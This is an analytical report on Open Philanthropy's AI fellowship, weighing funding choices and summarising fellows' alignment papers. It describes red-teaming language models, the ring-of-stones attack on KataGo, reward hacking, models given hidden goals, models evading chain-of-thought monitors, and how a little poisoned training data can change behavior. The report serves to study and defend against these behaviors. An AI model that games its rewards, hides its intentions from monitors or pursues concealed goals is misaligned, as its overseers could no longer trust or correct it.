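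In 2016, Karnofsky warned that a funder could do harm by promoting lines of research without the support of leading researchers, because people might then take all work on AI risk less seriously. He also worried that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber" made up of its closest advisers and the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Funding talented students from outside that community was a sensible response to both worries, because they could win respect that insiders couldn't and might notice mistakes that insiders had stopped noticing.

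The respect might not extend to alignment research, though. If most fellows kept working on ordinary topics, other students could conclude that Open Philanthropy paid well for excellent machine learning research and favored applications that discussed long-term effects, without learning whether alignment was a good career.

### The case for committed students

A writer posting as "anon a" on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that funders should offer scholarships to committed AI safety students more generally. Funders already supported several narrow groups of young researchers, including Open Philanthropy's fellows, research scholars at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and some independent researchers. Anon a reasoned that the worldwide pool of PhD students interested in safety was stronger in total than any one of these groups, because it included them, and thought it was not much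 weaker on average. Anon a concluded that if the narrow groups were worth funding, the wider pool should be too.

The writer proposed up to three scholarships a year. The writer argued that students with their own funding could negotiate for the best supervisor and the most freedom, and that an interested student was one of the best ways to get a professor interested in a new topic. The writer also anticipated several objections. A funder worried about attracting students whom good departments had declined to fund could require a place at a top-ten university. A funder worried about the politics of AI safety within the wider field could choose students whose topics connected to mainstream work. Reading roughly 100 applications a year would take little time compared with the research that three students could do in five years.

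Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI grants, replied that she would not give the full case for the fellowship but wanted to correct some points. She said the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers", so they were not part of the wider pool. Even if they had been, their quality would have been weak evidence of the pool's average. For example, if ten fellows scored 9 out of 10 and 90 other students scored 5, the average would be 5.4. Olsson also doubted the claim that more students from top schools were going into AI safety than into economics.

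In reply, anon a wrote that the reason for funding the fellows was apparently quite different if they were not expected to do safety research, and left them out of the comparison. To anon a, students interested in safety at departments ranked roughly 10th to 30th still seemed comparable to the other groups that funders supported. Anon a also edited the post to clarify that its claim about economics was meant to cover only economists working on questions about the long-term future.

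Olsson's description of the fellows was right on average, and it fits the profiles of the first classes. But anon a read too much into her reply, because she had not said that Open Philanthropy expected most fellows to stay that way. Karnofsky had already told MacAskill that he hoped the fellows would become leading safety researchers. The fellowship and the proposed scholarships therefore had much the same goal, and differed in whether they started with the most talented students or the most committed ones.

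Another commenter asked how much freedom a scholarship would give students, since good candidates rarely go without funding and even those with scholarships usually need a topic that excites their supervisor. They guessed that the fellowship might mostly be an attempt to buy prestige for safety. In reply, anon a said that a funder could pick students whose supervisors were already interested in safety, and that committed students were more likely than other young researchers to stay in the field.

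None of this explains why Open Philanthropy did not also fund many more committed students. It probably had the money, since Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that it could pay for the best opportunities it saw in AI without coming close to using up its capital. Staff time was scarcer, as Karnofsky had written in 2016, and judging whether a less proven student would do good alignment research takes a lot of time.

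A committed student whom Open Philanthropy turned down had some other ways to fund a PhD. Open Philanthropy paid for the two separate scholarships in 2018, and one commenter on the forum thought that other funds would probably support a few PhD students if they asked. A student with a place at a good department could usually rely on an assistantship. Rejected students could therefore still enter the field, though they might spend several years teaching or working on someone else's project. The availability of assistantships also weakens the case for the fellowship, because most of its winners would have finished their PhDs without it.

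### The risk of drift

A student with a mild interest in alignment and a strong record in another area, such as computer vision, could easily use the fellowship to continue working in that area. Open Philanthropy's main protection against this was to ask applicants to show an interest in alignment, but anyone who wanted the stipend could claim to have one.

Open Philanthropy could reply that it did not need every fellow to move into safety research. It was willing to make bets that would probably fail, as long as the few successes were large enough, and one very good alignment researcher might justify funding a whole class. It also did not sharply distinguish alignment from ordinary machine learning. When Karnofsky described safety to MacAskill, he included making systems that behave better and have fewer bugs, so a fellow who worked on robustness could be useful without thinking about superhuman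 AI.

The wide definition makes the bet safer but failure harder to detect, because almost any careful work on making models reliable would count as some kind of success, including work the student would have done anyway. The only way to tell whether fellows drifted is to compare what they did before and after the award.

### Holding fellows to a broad mandate

Open Philanthropy took what Dewey called a "personal, hands-on approach" to academic grants because its interests were unusual and hard to explain. It spent time with professors and students to work out which projects would be most useful. Fellows, by contrast, had a broad mandate, so a fellow who chose a topic unrelated to safety had not broken any promise.

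It made sense to give researchers this freedom because Open Philanthropy did not know which approach to alignment would work, and a student who must report progress on a fixed plan has trouble dropping it when a better one turns up. Karnofsky also generally preferred to choose people carefully and then leave the decisions to them.

Open Philanthropy gave up control over fellows' projects but said it wanted to check the results afterwards. It had finished an internal review of its AI grants by early 2018, before it chose any fellows. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky reported new reviews only for criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, and announced plans for a more independent evaluation team. By the next report, staff had completed one major case study and were working on several smaller ones. Karnofsky said these were internal and that many drew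 on frank conversations unsuitable for publication.

Judging the first fellows as early as 2020 would have been unfair, since Karnofsky had said that philanthropy generally takes five to 20 years to show results. But Open Philanthropy could have announced in advance what it would count as success, for example the number of fellows working mainly on alignment five years after their award. Such a target would not have restricted anyone's research, and would have made the bet much easier to assess later.

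### What academic careers reward

Machine learning PhD students need to publish papers at a few large conferences, where reviewers look for clear results on problems they recognize. Some of the hardest questions in alignment have no accepted test, such as how to tell whether a system much more capable than its designers is really trying to do what they want. A student could work on such a question for two years and have nothing to submit.

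Some people in the alignment community think PhD funding is a poor way to pay for work on the core of the problem. They argue that academic success and progress on alignment are different goals, so a funder should tell students that it will not judge them by publications. But hiring committees would still count papers, and supervisors would still prefer projects they understood. Supervisors also have an incentive to exaggerate their interest in alignment when it brings in a funded student.

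A PhD offers several years of fairly secure funding, which few other jobs do. With a relaxed adviser, a student has time to try two ambitious projects and fail at one. Writing for conferences also teaches students to explain their ideas to people who don't already agree with them. Peer review has some value in a young field, where a researcher's only other critics might be friends.

Open Philanthropy could not easily have protected fellows from academic incentives, because its plan relied on those incentives. Fellows could make safety research respectable only by earning the respect of other machine learning researchers, which meant writing the kind of papers those researchers already valued. How much this matters depends on what alignment turns out to require. If progress comes mostly from work on learning from human feedback, robustness and interpretability, academic rewards pull students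 in roughly the right direction. If conferences do not recognize the central problems, the fellowship was likely to produce good research on peripheral problems and rather little on the central ones.

Some machine learning researchers told Dewey that the work needed to make AI useful would solve alignment along the way, while others thought there were many open problems that nobody knew how to approach. Most were somewhere in between. He thought starting early was reasonable in either case, because building a larger field than necessary would be a small loss.

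### An illustrative comparison

The choice between talent and commitment depends on a few assumptions, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a funder can support, at the same cost, either ten talented students who each have a 20 percent chance of turning to safety research or ten committed students who each have a 90 percent chance of staying in it. Each talented student who turns to safety produces three units of useful safety research, compared with one unit for each committed student who stays.

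The talented group produces 10 × 0.2 × 3 = 6 units on average, and the committed group produces 10 × 0.9 × 1 = 9. Talented students would have to be more than 4.5 times as productive as committed students for their group to produce more. There is also about an 11 percent chance that none of the ten talented students turns to safety.

But this calculation gives the funder credit for research that would have happened anyway. The award's effect depends on how much it changes each student's chance of doing safety research. The table holds output per student constant and varies what would have happened without the award.

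| Chance that a talented student does safety research, without → with the award | Chance for a committed student, without → with the award | Units gained from ten talented students | Units gained from ten committed students |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 5% → 20% | 80% → 90% | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 5% → 20% | 50% → 90% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 18% → 20% | 80% → 90% | 0.6 | 1.0 |

In the top row, the talented group does far better because most of the committed students would have found a way to do safety research without help. In the middle row, its lead almost disappears because many committed students would have had to give up safety research without the award. In the bottom row, the committed group does better because nearly all the talented students who turn to safety would have done so anyway.

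The assumption that talented students produce three times as much also needs some defense. It could be too low, since a few people often do a large share of the important work in a field, but it could be too high if the most talented students have the best offers elsewhere and the strongest of the ten therefore don't turn to safety. A talented student may also need a year or two to learn what a committed one already knows.

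The example also leaves out the fellows who never turn to safety. If each of the eight such fellows in an average group later contributed half a unit by hiring safety researchers or encouraging students to take up alignment, the talented group would gain another four units, though the funder could take credit only for the part the award caused. Some of the eight might instead make AI more capable, which a funder worried about catastrophe could count as a loss.

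## What did fellows publish on AI alignment?

An award-period paper is one first made public after Open Philanthropy announced the fellow's class and before the fellow left the PhD. Earlier papers can show what kind of student Open Philanthropy chose, but not what its money paid for. The definition can still include papers written mostly before the award, because researchers usually finish most of the work on a paper a few months before posting it. Most of the fellows who worked on alignment belonged to the last three classes, which received their awards in May 2020, April 2021 and April 2022.

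### Goal misgeneralization, a paper from before the award

Langosco, Koch and colleagues posted the first version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* in May 2021, eleven months before Lauro Langosco became a fellow in April 2022, so the paper should not be credited to the fellowship. It appeared at a major conference in summer 2022. Its acknowledgements list Open Philanthropy as a funder but do not name a grant, so the money may not have come from the fellowship. The paper is good evidence that Open Philanthropy picked someone already doing alignment research.

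The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. An agent can fail in a new environment because its skills no longer work there. Langosco and his co-authors studied a different failure, in which the skills still work but the agent uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They thought this could be more dangerous, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

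Their main example was CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. The reward was correct throughout, but going right and getting the coin earned the same reward in training, and the agent learned to go right.

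Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. This remedy is harder to apply outside a game, because developers must already know which two goals their training data fails to separate.

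Langosco and colleagues also tried to define goal misgeneralization precisely. Under their definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward but its path is more probable for an agent pursuing some goal than for one following a fixed program with no goal. In a small grid world, the definition correctly distinguished an agent heading for the wrong square from one that was stuck. They acknowledged that calculating these probabilities quickly becomes impractical for larger systems.

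### Finding what a language model knows

Collin Burns's paper on latent knowledge is a much clearer example of alignment research from the award period. Open Philanthropy chose him in 2021, and he posted the paper in December 2022 while he was a PhD student at Berkeley. Its acknowledgements mention the fellowship.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) asked whether researchers could get correct answers out of a language model without trusting the text it produces. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may learn to produce errors the raters can't detect. In both cases the model could still represent the correct answer internally, because representing what is true is useful for many tasks.

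Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), first turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run both texts through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They then subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the most obvious difference between the two texts in a pair would be the last word.

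Finally, they train a probe, a very simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability that the text is true. They never give the probe any correct answers. Instead they choose its weights to minimize a loss, a measure of error, with two terms:

- **Consistency:** [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²
- **Confidence:** the smaller of p(yes) and p(no), squared

Here p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" texts. The first term is small when the two add up to about one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. But a probe could keep this term small by always giving 0.5 to both. The second term penalizes this, since it is small only when at least one probability is close to zero. The table shows the loss for a few invented cases.

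| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To answer a question, the method averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no). In the first row this gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". But the loss alone doesn't determine whether a high value means true or false. Burns and his co-authors scored both labelings in their tests and reported the better one.

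They tried CCS on six language models and ten sets of questions, but left one model out of the average because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten sets, including some of the test questions. Across the other five, CCS was 71.2 percent accurate on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. Its accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. A probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7 percent, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

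The result most relevant to alignment came from misleading prompts. When the researchers put a series of wrong answers before the question, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The model seems to have encoded correct answers that it did not output. But the researchers noted that the model behaved similarly when the preceding answers were correct, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. They also did not test the method on a deceptive model.

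### Do the probes find knowledge?

Burns and his co-authors' central argument for CCS was that truth is consistent in a way that few other features inside a model are. A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind disputed this argument in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), proving that any feature that sorts questions into two groups can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly.

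To prove this, let h be any such feature, for instance one that equals 1 if the question contains a number and 0 if it doesn't. A probe can give p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence term is zero too. This probe would have the lowest possible loss while answering "Yes" to every question with a number in it and "No" to every other question.

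The proof shows only that such a probe could exist. Training might still find the truth if truth were the easiest feature to find, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked the model to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, had learned to detect the added word perfectly.

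In a more realistic version, a character called Alice gave her opinion of each review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The authors pointed out that the probes may have been tracking what Alice believed, or just checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the label at the end. In a third experiment, Alice's opinion of the text was never stated, but she was described as always answering wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while doing well on other topics.

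Burns had suggested that a model might contain only a few features that look like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and his co-authors disagreed, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet. The disagreement matters for alignment because a supervisor would most need the model's own knowledge when people are wrong. A method that can't distinguish that knowledge from what the model expects a person to believe would fail in those cases.

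I think the critique is convincing about the theory behind CCS, though it leaves the practical results largely intact.

The method did work on ordinary prompts, in both Farquhar's experiments and the original ones. But in the original tests, a simpler technique, which takes the direction in which the paired activations differ most, reached 70.1 percent, compared with 71.2 percent for the method. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing the two texts in each pair, and little from the consistency argument.

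Researchers have since tried to fix the approach. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to an unstated assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the "Yes" and "No" endings are removed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that only the more capable models have a consistent internal direction for truth, and warns that probes probably detect a mixture of truth and widely accepted belief.

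After leaving their PhDs, Burns and another former fellow, Ethan Perez, helped write *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which continues research Burns began as a fellow. The paper describes a successor to CCS that searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. The new method scored 90.9 percent on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where CCS scored 63 percent. On a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 77 percent and CCS scored 67 percent.

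### Using one model to test another

Perez, a member of the 2020 class, worked on finding harmful behavior in language models before users do. Developers had mostly relied on people to write test questions, which is slow and expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the questions instead. A second model answered them, and a classifier trained to recognize offensive text scored the answers. People then needed to review only the failures, which they could search for patterns.

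The team tested a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The chatbot gave offensive replies to more than 18,000 of about 500,000 generated questions, or about 3.7 percent. Training the question-writing model to provoke such replies raised the rate considerably but made its questions repetitive. Testers need varied questions as well as a high failure rate to find all the ways a model can fail. The team used the same approach to look for leaked training data and personal contact information.

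If the classifier misses a type of harm, the test will miss it too, however many questions the first model writes. The method is also better suited to finding offensive language than the subtler failures that worry alignment researchers, such as a convincing answer with an error nobody notices.

The paper came out in February 2022, while Perez was a PhD student at New York University. He thanked Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation for fellowship support. He led the research, but did it at DeepMind, which had the chatbot and the computers to run it, so the fellowship deserves at most part of the credit.

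Perez also contributed to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a larger study at Anthropic that used human testers. The study released 38,961 attacks and compared models of three sizes. Models trained on human feedback were harder to attack the larger they were, while the other types showed no clear trend.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Before his award, Adam Gleave of the 2022 class had tricked AI players into failing, but those players were not especially good at their games, and better ones might have been harder to trick. He and his co-authors therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays the board game far better than any human.

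Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat only one Go program, KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

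The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early and lose on a technicality of the scoring rules. After the researchers blocked this trick, a new adversary found a more serious weakness, letting KataGo build a large ring of stones and then capturing all of it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent until just before the capture.

Using this "cyclic" attack, the adversary won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It otherwise played Go badly and lost to human amateurs.

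One author, a strong Go player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Others have since used the attack to beat several other leading programs, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

Gleave and his co-authors posted the paper in November 2022, just before the award period ended. His professional profile on The Org dates the end of his PhD to that December. His CV lists the fellowship under 2021, not 2022, but the paper falls within the award period with either year. He had already started this line of work when Open Philanthropy announced his award.

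### Attempts to defend the Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions partway through the attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary won 47 percent of games against a defended version that used 4,096 steps of search.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense again and tried two more. Gleave, one of the senior authors, was by then at FAR.AI, the safety research nonprofit he had co-founded. For the second defense, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the original design had caused the weakness.

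| Defense | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (the 2022 program) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on positions from known attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The table's rows come from different programs and adversaries, so they don't reliably show which defense is best. The first two defenses made attacks harder. For example, one new adversary beat the nine-round program in 81 percent of games at 512 steps of search, but in only 4 percent at 4,096 steps.

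All three defenses still failed against an adversary trained to beat them, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring of stones. A novice can learn to spot the ring after one explanation, but the programs apparently learned each variation separately. Tseng and colleagues concluded that it is easy to defend against any fixed attack but hard to defend against someone who can keep looking for new ones.

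Go should be an easy case for robustness, because the rules are fixed, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and the programs play far better than people. The results are therefore fairly strong evidence against the idea that AI systems will become robust just by becoming more capable. They are weaker evidence about how often other systems would fail this way, because developers train those systems differently.

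### Hendrycks's benchmarks

Dan Hendrycks, who joined the fellowship in 2020, focused on building benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. He released two influential ones within about four months of his award, so they meet the award-period rule, but he must have begun them before the award. Burns, who became a fellow a year later, co-authored both.

The first was ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues presented in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). It has more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral judgment. In one part, a model reads two short scenarios and must assign a higher value to the one most people would find more pleasant. This resembles reward learning, because the model learns a numerical value from human comparisons. The dataset excludes moral dilemmas that people disagree on.

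The second, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), usually called MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25 percent right. The largest version of GPT-3, then the leading language model, scored 43.9 percent, and the authors estimated that experts in each subject would score about 90 percent.

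MMLU is no longer hard for the best models. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and later models have passed 90. Gema and colleagues, in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), estimated that about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so small differences between leading models mean very little.

### Do these benchmarks measure safety or capability?

MMLU mainly tested knowledge, and AI companies soon used it to advertise their models' capabilities. Someone worried about rapid AI progress could object that a good test of this kind gives developers a target and helps them reach it sooner. But MMLU also made progress easier for outsiders to follow, and people preparing for more capable AI need to know how capable it is.

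ETHICS is more interesting because it was intended as a step towards alignment. A system can't reliably act on human values it doesn't understand, so it makes sense to test that understanding. But a high score shows only that a model can predict moral judgments. It is weak evidence that the model will act on them, since a system could know what people consider wrong and do it anyway, as a con artist does.

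Hendrycks later helped make a version of this criticism himself, as a co-author of a 2024 paper led by Ren and Basart. *Safetywashing* compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with a general measure of their capability. Scores on several of the benchmarks, including ETHICS, closely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues argued that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, and that safety researchers should prefer tests on which more capable models do not automatically do better.

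A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with models' capabilities. If models understand ethics better as they become more capable, that is good news and worth knowing. It also suggests that moral understanding needs less special effort from safety researchers than problems that persist or get worse with capability.

Hendrycks also tried to set priorities for the field. With Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, he wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which divides the subject into robustness, alignment, monitoring models for problems, and risks from how people and institutions use AI, such as weak cybersecurity. Its approach was similar to that of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written.

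### When a measure of success stops working

Cassidy Laidlaw studied reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. It can happen when designers reward a proxy, a measurable substitute for what they want. For example, a video site might use watch time as a proxy for how much people value its videos. The proxy may work well at first but fail once a system is heavily optimized to increase it.

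Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan defined reward hacking precisely in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a reference policy, an existing and reasonably safe way of behaving. A proxy is useful if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under that policy. Reward hacking happens when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how different the new policy's situations and actions are from those of the reference policy. Then:

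true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √D] / r

The proxy is partly the true reward and partly an unrelated remainder. A new policy might increase the proxy by increasing only the remainder, but how far it moves from the reference policy limits how much it can gain this way. Any gain beyond that limit must come from the true reward.

Suppose r is 0.6, so √(1 − r²) is 0.8. A cautious policy with D = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9 has a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.6, or about 0.17. The same lower bound for a bolder policy with D = 4 and a proxy gain of 1.2 is (1.2 − 1.6) / 0.6, or about −0.67. The bolder policy scores higher on the proxy, but its true performance could be considerably worse than the reference policy's.

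This suggests penalizing a system for ending up in unfamiliar situations. Developers who train language models on human feedback more often penalize changes in the probability of each action. The two penalties can differ a lot, since a slight but constant change in steering barely alters each action but will eventually take a car off the road. In the paper's experiments, penalizing unfamiliar situations generally worked better, both in training a language model and in simulations that included traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose management.

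The strength of the guarantee depends on the reference policy and the correlation r. If nobody can measure the true reward, r must be estimated. A system that must do something entirely new will also have to move far from any existing policy. Laidlaw deferred his fellowship until 2023 and posted the paper in March 2024, so it falls within his award period.

### Looking ahead in chess

Erik Jenner, also in the 2022 class, studied whether a neural network can learn to plan without anyone programming it to. This matters for alignment because a system that works out the consequences of its actions may pursue a wrong goal more effectively than one that follows simple rules of thumb.

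In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The full program searches through possible moves, but they switched the search off and examined only the network, which chooses a move directly from the position. They used puzzles in which the best move works only because of a follow-up two turns later.

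They first replaced parts of the network's activations with those from a slightly different position, to see which parts affected its choice. The activations for the square of the follow-up move were unusually important, even though that move had not happened yet. They then trained a probe that predicted the follow-up move from the activations with 92 percent accuracy.

Together, these results are good evidence that the network considers some future moves. The first experiment is particularly useful because it shows that the information affects the network's choice of move, which a probe alone can't show. But the puzzles were selected to require looking ahead, and the network had solved them. The results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions, or whether it compares many alternatives as a search program does.

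### Other fellows and more recent work

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues showed that a language model can sometimes infer a fact that its training data only hints at, which makes it harder to keep dangerous knowledge from a model by deleting explicit mentions of it. Usman Anwar and colleagues, including Jenner and Langosco, set out 18 open problems in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024). Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that developers should align AI with standards suited to its social role, such as those for a good assistant, rather than with people's preferences.

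Several fellows were still publishing on alignment in 2025. Treutlein helped lead *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three of the teams found it. Jenner co-wrote *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), which found that models had difficulty hiding their intentions when a task was hard enough to require reasoning in writing.

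## What did fellows publish on robustness, interpretability and the social effects of machine learning?

Many fellows did mainstream machine learning research that could help with safety, though they did not present it as a response to the risks of advanced AI. They made image classifiers harder to fool, traced predictions back to training data, tested methods for explaining models, and studied harms from systems already in use. Only some of this work is close to alignment as Open Philanthropy defined it. Other researchers were pursuing several of the same ideas, so much of the work might have happened without the fellowship.

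### Making image classifiers harder to fool

A classifier that labels a photo correctly can mislabel it after someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered photo an adversarial example. By 2019 they had evidence that training a classifier to resist these changes takes far more photos than ordinary training, which is expensive if people have to label every photo.

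Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that most of the extra photos used to train an image classifier to resist adversarial attacks do not need labels. They posted the paper in May 2019, a year after Aditi Raghunathan became a fellow. Its acknowledgements list fellowships from Open Philanthropy and Google.

Carmon and colleagues began with a simplified problem in which a classifier must separate two clouds of points. Earlier research had shown that if n labeled examples are enough for decent accuracy on unaltered points, resisting small changes takes roughly ε²√(d/n) times as many. Here d is the number of values that describe each point, and ε is the largest change an attacker can make to any one of them. Carmon and colleagues proved that n labels are enough for robustness too, if the remaining examples are supplied without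 labels. The intuition is that a robust classifier must give the same answer for a photo and for slightly altered copies of it, and researchers can train for this consistency without knowing the right answer.

For real photos, they first train an ordinary classifier on the labeled ones and use it to guess labels for a much larger unlabeled set. They then train a new classifier on both sets, searching for the small alteration to each photo that most changes the classifier's answer and penalizing that change. They tested this method, robust self-training, on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photos in ten categories, plus 500,000 unlabeled photos.

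| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary photos | Accuracy under the strongest attack tested |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leading earlier method, labeled photos only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training, with unlabeled photos | 96.4% | 0% |
| Robust self-training, with unlabeled photos | 89.7% | 62.5% |

Ordinary self-training had the best accuracy on normal photos but zero accuracy under attack, so the extra photos help only if training also penalizes inconsistent answers. On a dataset of house numbers, adding 531,000 unlabeled images raised accuracy under attack from 75.3 to 86.0 percent. Adding the same images with their true labels raised it only slightly more, to 86.4 percent.

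The best CIFAR-10 classifier still misclassified more than a third of the photos under attack, even though the attacker could change each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a limit that real attackers don't have to follow.

Three other groups published similar ideas at about the same time. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) came out in the same month as Raghunathan's paper and used photos from the same collection to improve on the previous best result by 4 percent. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) followed in June. Even without Raghunathan's fellowship, researchers would almost certainly have learned that unlabeled data helps. Her paper added some things the others lacked, such as mathematical guarantees against every attack up to a certain size.

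A limit on pixel changes has no close equivalent for a chatbot, since an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt. But the practice of testing a defense against an attack designed specifically to beat it has carried over from this research to language models. Carmon and colleagues tuned an attack against their own classifier, and also used an attack that Nicholas Carlini had co-invented. Carlini later helped apply the same principle to language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses and broke most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

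### Tracing a prediction to its training data

Andrew Ilyas's best-known paper on robustness is *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. He and his co-authors argued that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the right label but people can't see, so an attacker can mislead them by changing those patterns. The paper appeared in May 2019, the month of Ilyas's award, so the fellowship could not have paid for the research.

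*Datamodels*, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues posted in February 2022, is a better example of Ilyas's work as a fellow. He was then in the fourth year of his PhD. The team wanted to predict how a classifier would treat a particular photo if the classifier had been trained on a different selection of data.

To do this, they trained 300,000 small classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each test photo, they recorded every classifier's margin, which is its score for the correct category minus its highest score for a wrong one, so a positive margin means the classifier got the photo right. They then fitted a simple formula that gives each training photo a weight and predicts the margin by adding up the weights of the photos included in training.

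Suppose the predicted margin for a photo of a dog is 0.6 with all the training data, and two of the training photos have weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Removing both should lower the margin to −0.2, so the classifier would misclassify the photo. The real formulas have up to 50,000 weights, but the researchers pushed most of them towards zero because they expected each prediction to depend on relatively few photos.

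The correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99 for new random selections of data. It was still 0.96 when the researchers removed specific groups of photos, which the formulas had not been fitted to predict. This accuracy is surprising because the formulas only add up weights, while training a neural network is complicated.

The formulas also showed that many correct answers depend on very little data. For about half of the test photos, removing roughly 200 to 250 well-chosen training photos, at most 0.5 percent of the total, made classifiers get the answer wrong. Mislabeling 35 training photos had the same effect. This matters for safety because someone who controls a tiny part of a system's training data could change a specific behavior without noticeably affecting the rest.

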